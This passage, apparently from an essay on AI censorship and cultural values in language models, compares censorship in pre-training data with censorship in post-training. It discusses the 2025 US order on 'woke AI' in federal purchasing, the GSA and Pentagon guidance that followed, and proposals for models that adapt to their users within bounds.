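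But users are more likely to notice censorship at these stages. Journalists at the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. A user who sees this knows that something is missing and can ask another model. Users can also look for wording that gets past the restriction, which some defenders of free speech compare to using a VPN to avoid internet censorship. If the developer had removed the subject from the corpus, the model might give a fluent but incomplete answer, and no rewording could recover the missing facts.

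Ball and Hackemann are right that filtering the pre-training corpus would be the deeper form of censorship, but it is hard to do for a famous event because filters miss documents and a web search can supply what the corpus lacked. For well-known subjects, post-training and controls on the running system are the greater danger at present. Filtering would be more dangerous for local events recorded in a small language, which may appear in only a few thousand documents.

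Pre-training data can also spread censorship to other countries if foreign developers use it. The *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models.

Ball and Hackemann acknowledge the objection that censors have simpler methods, such as banning foreign models. But a ban works much better when the state can offer a capable replacement. A national model is therefore least threatening where citizens remain free to use others.

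### The American order on neutrality

Democratic governments also set conditions on what models say. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy, objectivity and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as Vikings and America's founders.

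The order regulates government purchases, so a company that ignores it can still sell to everyone else. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as its instructions to the model or its test results. The order tells officials to avoid, where practicable, demanding the model's parameters.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) followed in December with detailed guidance. Agencies must request a summary of the model, its system or its data, along with rules for acceptable use. For sensitive uses, they may also ask what the developer did in pre-training and post-training to affect factual accuracy, which training took place abroad, and what the developer changed to comply with another government's rules. The answer to that last question could reveal another country's political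 requirements. The guidance does not call for the corpus itself.

The order was still in force in October 2026, but agencies were applying it differently. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. The clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments, and requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had objected to an earlier draft (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Pentagon, by contrast, said in a memo of 20 October that compliance with the order was mandatory, and supplied model contract language (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).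 The December 2025 guidance will lapse after two years unless the government extends it.

The order shows how hard it is to legislate neutrality. It names DEI as ideology but gives no comparable example from the other side. Its demand for truth would be popular, but people disagree about whom to trust when experts and critics conflict. The new purchasing clause also lets the government run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Unless the government publishes those tests, companies and citizens can't know what it counts as ideological.

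The effects could also spread beyond government. Ball and Hackemann warn that companies may apply the strictest rules they face to all users, to avoid the cost of separate versions. They had China's market in mind, but a large American contract could have the same effect.

The purchasing clause does exempt models from some requirements about foreign control if their developers publish the architecture, parameters, code and data, but not if they publish only the parameters. A government that cared about inspection could use the same distinction to reward developers who publish their corpus.

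### Models that adapt to their users

A country could avoid choosing one set of values by using a model that knows many cultures and adapts to the person asking. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a proposal by Kirk and colleagues for "personalisation within bounds", which lets users adjust a model as they like within a community's rules. About 12% of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's respondents wanted a model to adapt to the situation or the person, and 1% explicitly opposed personalization. Many distinguished what a model should do by default from what it might do on request.

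Suppose siblings ask a model how to divide their mother's estate. Some families may want to follow Islamic rules of inheritance, and others may want equal shares. The model could ask which they prefer, explain the consequences, and say what the law of their country allows. This requires a broad corpus and post-training that teaches the model to ask.

Someone must still set the default for users who state no preference. That default can easily favour one culture, as JEV's American-leaning answers showed. A developer could have the model infer users' values from their language or location, but an Arabic speaker may be a Christian or an atheist, and a woman in Jakarta may be asking because she disagrees with her family's customs. The model would then give her the majority's view again, and she might never learn that it had based its answer on an inference about her.

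Someone must also set the limits, and people disagree about what they should be. One respondent wrote that a model should never refuse to discuss a certain topic, while another wanted it never to recommend anything unfair or illegal. If the limits follow national law, a government that bans criticism can ban it in the model, but if the developer sets them, a foreign company again decides for everyone.

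Ball and Hackemann think no single model will be neutral, so they prefer a variety of competing models, much as readers rely on several newspapers. This would give English speakers plenty of choice, but Hakka speakers may have only one model that works well in their language, so the default and the limits matter most for them. A document short enough for a parliament to debate could set out both, and anyone with access to the model could test whether it followed each rule.
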